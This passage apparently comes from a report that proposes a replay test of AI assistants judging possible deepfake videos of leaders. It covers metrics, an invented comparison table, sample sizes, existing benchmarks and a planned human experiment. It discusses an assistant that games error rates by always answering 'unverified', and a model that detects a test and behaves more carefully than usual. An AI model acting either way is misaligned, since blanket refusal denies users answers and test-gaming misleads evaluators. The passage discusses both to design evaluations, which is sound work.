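| Consistency | Pairs of answers that agree ÷ all pairs of answers about the same clip at the same moment |
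| Speed of correction | Median time from the first fact-check to the first right verdict |
| Triage score | Points earned on the rubric ÷ points available |

Consistency can be measured as the share of pairs of answers that match. Suppose an assistant answers the same question ten times, calling the clip fake seven times and giving no verdict three times. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on "fake" and three agree on no verdict, so its consistency is 24 ÷ 45, or 53%. Testers should calculate this separately for repeats of one wording and for different wordings, to help distinguish an assistant that changes its answer at random from one that agrees with whatever the user assumes.

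To measure calibration, the testers can ask for the chance that the clip is fake after they have recorded the ordinary reply, so that the extra question doesn't affect it. They group the clips by the chance the assistant gave, then compare the average chance in each group with the share that really were fake:

calibration error = sum over groups of (clips in group ÷ all clips) × gap between stated chance and actual share

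Suppose the assistant assesses 100 clips. It gives 40 of them a 90% chance of being fake, and 32 (80%) are fake. It gives the other 60 a 30% chance, and 18 (30%) are fake. The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 10 points and zero. Weighted by each group's share of the clips, the calibration error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0, or 4 points.

To measure how quickly an assistant corrects itself, testers need to run extra checks, perhaps 5, 15 and 60 minutes after the fact-check appears. Clips that the assistant never gets right must be included in the calculation as "never", because leaving them out would make an assistant that often fails to correct itself look quick.

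Graders using the triage rubric can give up to two points for each of the six parts of a good reply, from the clip's present status to when to ask again. A reply would get no points for a claimed search that isn't in the log. The toolkit that accompanied the EBU and BBC study of news answers lists further faults that graders could look for, including oversensitivity to a question's wording, refusal to answer legitimate questions and an overconfident tone.

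### The assistant that never makes a mistake

The results below are invented. They compare three assistants on a test with 50 fake and 50 authentic clips. The first assistant always answers "unverified" and, when asked for a number, gives a 50% chance that the clip is fake. The second always guesses and claims to be 95% sure. The third uses triage.

| | Always "unverified" | Always guesses | Uses triage |
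|---|---|---|---|
| **After one hour** | | | |
| False confirmations | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| False debunks | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| Share given a verdict | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 20 points | 6 points |
| Average score (k = 9) | 0 | −1.50 | +0.10 |
| **After the first fact-check** | | | |
| False confirmations | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| False debunks | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Share given a verdict | 0% | 100% | 95% |
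| Average score (k = 9) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| **Over the whole test** | | | |
| Consistency | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Speed of correction | Never | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Triage score | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The first assistant has the best error rates and consistency. It is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the clips are fake. After one hour, it is only just behind the assistant that uses triage even on the average score, which subtracts nine points for each wrong verdict.

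Testers can detect an assistant that always answers "unverified" by measuring the share of clips it gives a verdict on after the fact-check is published. By then a search would find a reliable answer, but the assistant still gives no verdict on any of the 100 clips. The same share after one hour would be much weaker evidence against it, since there may have been little to find. The assistant also does poorly on the triage score, because "unverified" doesn't tell the user what it checked or what to do.

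Some clips can be settled early, however, so the testers should also ask experts to decide which ones, using only the material saved at each moment. *LiveFact*, the test by Xu and colleagues, does something similar with written news claims. When it supplied only the earliest evidence, always answering "ambiguous" would have been 84.2% accurate. None of the 18 models in the main comparison did that well, including GPT-5.2, which scored 80.7%.

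Xu and colleagues also report the F1 score averaged equally over real, fake and ambiguous claims, which avoids rewarding a model for always answering "ambiguous". That strategy would score about 30%, while GPT-5.2 scored 64.2%. The replay could use the same average at each moment.

### How many clips are enough?

If an assistant makes five mistakes on 100 clips, its error rate is 5%, but its true rate could easily be higher or lower. For e errors on n clips, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small error rates, gives this 95% confidence interval, where p = e ÷ n and z = 1.96:

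(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If 5 of 100 test answers are misleading, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The same result could come from an assistant that misleads one user in 45 or from one that misleads one in nine.

The false-debunk rate is less certain still, because it uses only the authentic half of the clips. In the invented table, the triage assistant wrongly debunked two of 50 after an hour, a rate of 4% with an interval of about 1% to 13%. Testers would need roughly 430 clips per assistant to reliably tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one, or somewhat fewer if both assistants judge the same clips.

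Repeated runs can't replace more clips, because an assistant that misreads a video once will probably misread it again. Ten answers about one clip therefore give much less information than one answer about each of ten clips. If the correlation between repeats is 0.8, asking about each of 100 clips ten times produces 1,000 answers but gives about as much information as 122 independent answers.

### What existing tests can contribute

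Full Fact already questions AI services just before and just after it publishes a fact-check, and the second round covers one of the four moments. This takes little extra work because the reporters are already checking the claim, and the "before" answers can't draw on the unpublished fact-check. To turn this method into a replay, Full Fact would need to ask earlier, publish the right answers as well as the errors, and include more authentic footage. It is developing a benchmark, partly because no independent body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate, timely and consistent.

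The same-day news test by Suzgun and colleagues is a good way to compare assistants live. They questioned all six assistants at the same time each day, so no assistant's search engine had more time to pick up the news. But every question had a published answer, and no question involved a clip.

The largest of these tests graded by people is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and separating opinion from fact. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

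That study tested the products people actually use and graded whole answers, and a replay could do the same. The study's results also suggest that changing facts are a particular problem. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

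But the broadcasters asked about news in general, not about videos, and they didn't repeat the questions as evidence appeared. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The models they tested are now old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that it was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026.

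Newer tests use video. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, made 222 misleading videos that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't identify as misleading just from watching them. Nine models then had to find related footage online and explain what was false. GPT-5.5 did best, but found every false element in only 43.2% of the videos. It identified 98.9% of the false elements when other footage was used to exaggerate or play down an event, but only 11.1% when a face was swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on swapped faces, at 30.6%.

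The face-swap result is worrying for videos of leaders, although the researchers deliberately kept only videos that fooled those two models. The collection has no political category, and because it has no authentic videos, it can't be used to measure how often a model calls a real video fake.

*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) pairs 195 short videos with claims about them. The available evidence supported 97 of the claims, refuted 39 and could not settle 59. The system recognised nearly twice as many of the unsettled cases when it could stop and answer "insufficient" as when it ran the same search without that option. However, the models received written descriptions of frames and a transcript, so a cloned voice would have gone unnoticed.

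Recognising insufficient evidence has been hard for other systems. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in one recent competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

*VeriTaS* has the broadest coverage, with 5,334 videos and claims in 54 languages. Rothermel and colleagues tested models with web search on claims from early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest squared error, 0.183. Its error was higher for claims with videos (0.210) than for those with images (0.134). Tests on this collection must exclude evidence published after the claim, so they resemble the first moment of the replay, but they don't follow the claim as new evidence arrives.

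| Test | Uses recordings | Includes authentic or true items | Limits evidence by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Yes, through links | Few | Asks just before and after its article |
| Suzgun and colleagues | No | Yes | Same day, after publication |
| EBU and BBC | No | Ordinary news questions | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | As written descriptions | Yes | No |
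| Rothermel and colleagues | Yes | Half, mostly through corrected text | Excludes later evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Yes | Three days before, the same day and three days after |

### Where the replay could mislead

The testers can replace an assistant's search engine with an archive only if they control its tools, which they can do through an API but usually not in the app that people use. The app may have different instructions and a different model, and Full Fact couldn't tell which versions people were getting. An archive also makes each page searchable immediately, whereas a real search engine may take longer to find it.

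Testers could check for this by questioning the ordinary apps at the same four moments during the next crisis and recording the answers. Later they would replay the same clip through the API. If the answers differ a lot, the replay is a poor guide to what users see. A company could avoid most of the problem by letting outside testers connect an archive to its real product.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. The replay could reveal the test through a clock that doesn't match the news, an unfamiliar search tool or a long run of questions about disputed videos. Testers can make the dates consistent, copy the normal search format and mix in ordinary requests. They can also compare the replay with the live recordings. If the assistant abstains much more often in the replay, with the same evidence, it may have detected the test.

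People can't read 36,000 answers, so an AI model would have to grade most of them. It might score a reply higher for sounding careful, even if half of the reply is general warnings. Testers can check for this by adding five generic caveats to a mediocre reply. If the reply's triage score goes up, the grader needs better instructions. The grader should also record the verdict separately from the quality of the advice, and people should grade a random sample without seeing the grader's scores.

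Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues used a majority vote of three AI models, but all three were among the nine being tested. Rothermel and colleagues compared AI ratings with human ones and found that averaging four models' ratings gave less than half the squared error of GPT-5.2 alone. The best single model did nearly as well as the four-model average, so checking each grader against people may matter more than adding graders.

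The shortage of real leader clips is the hardest problem. Four Netanyahu videos from one week involve the same man, rumours and news sources, so they provide less evidence than clips from four separate crises. Testers could make deepfakes of real leaders, but one that leaked could cause the kind of crisis they are studying. Invented leaders are safer, but testers would also have to invent their official websites, past speeches and press coverage.

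Published clips also become less useful for testing over time, because later models may learn the answers in training. Rothermel and colleagues plan to add claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028, and consider only the newest quarter's claims generally suitable for reliable tests. Crises are too unpredictable to supply new leader clips every quarter, so a tester would have to keep some clips secret and publish only the results.

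### Testing the replies on people

An assistant could do well on every measure and still write replies that frightened people misunderstand. An experiment could test for this by asking about 2,400 adults to imagine living near the border of an invented country and showing them a video of its president announcing a strike. Each person would randomly receive either no reply or one of five: a false confirmation, a confident debunk, an empty refusal, a triage reply, or a triage reply with a rough probability.

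Participants would then estimate the chance that the president gave the speech and, separately, the chance that a strike is happening. They would also say whether they would forward the video and what they would do next: nothing, turn on alerts, find a shelter or leave home. A mock app with a working share button and an alert page would show what they do as well as what they intend.

Next, half of each group would learn that the video was real and the other half that it was fake, and everyone would answer again. This would show whether an early wrong answer makes people slower to accept a correction, and whether people who had read "I can't confirm whether this video is real or fake" had taken it to mean "fake". If 50% of people turned on alerts after one reply and 60% after another, an experiment with 400 people per reply would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

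The researchers should say at the start that the country is invented, and shouldn't recruit people in an active war zone. These precautions make the experiment safer but less frightening than a real crisis, so it may be better for comparing replies than for predicting how many people would flee.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact experiment. The closest experiments, by DeVerna and colleagues and by He and colleagues, used political headlines and did not involve decisions about safety. A follow-up could replace the headlines with the border clip, add a triage reply and ask people what they would do next.
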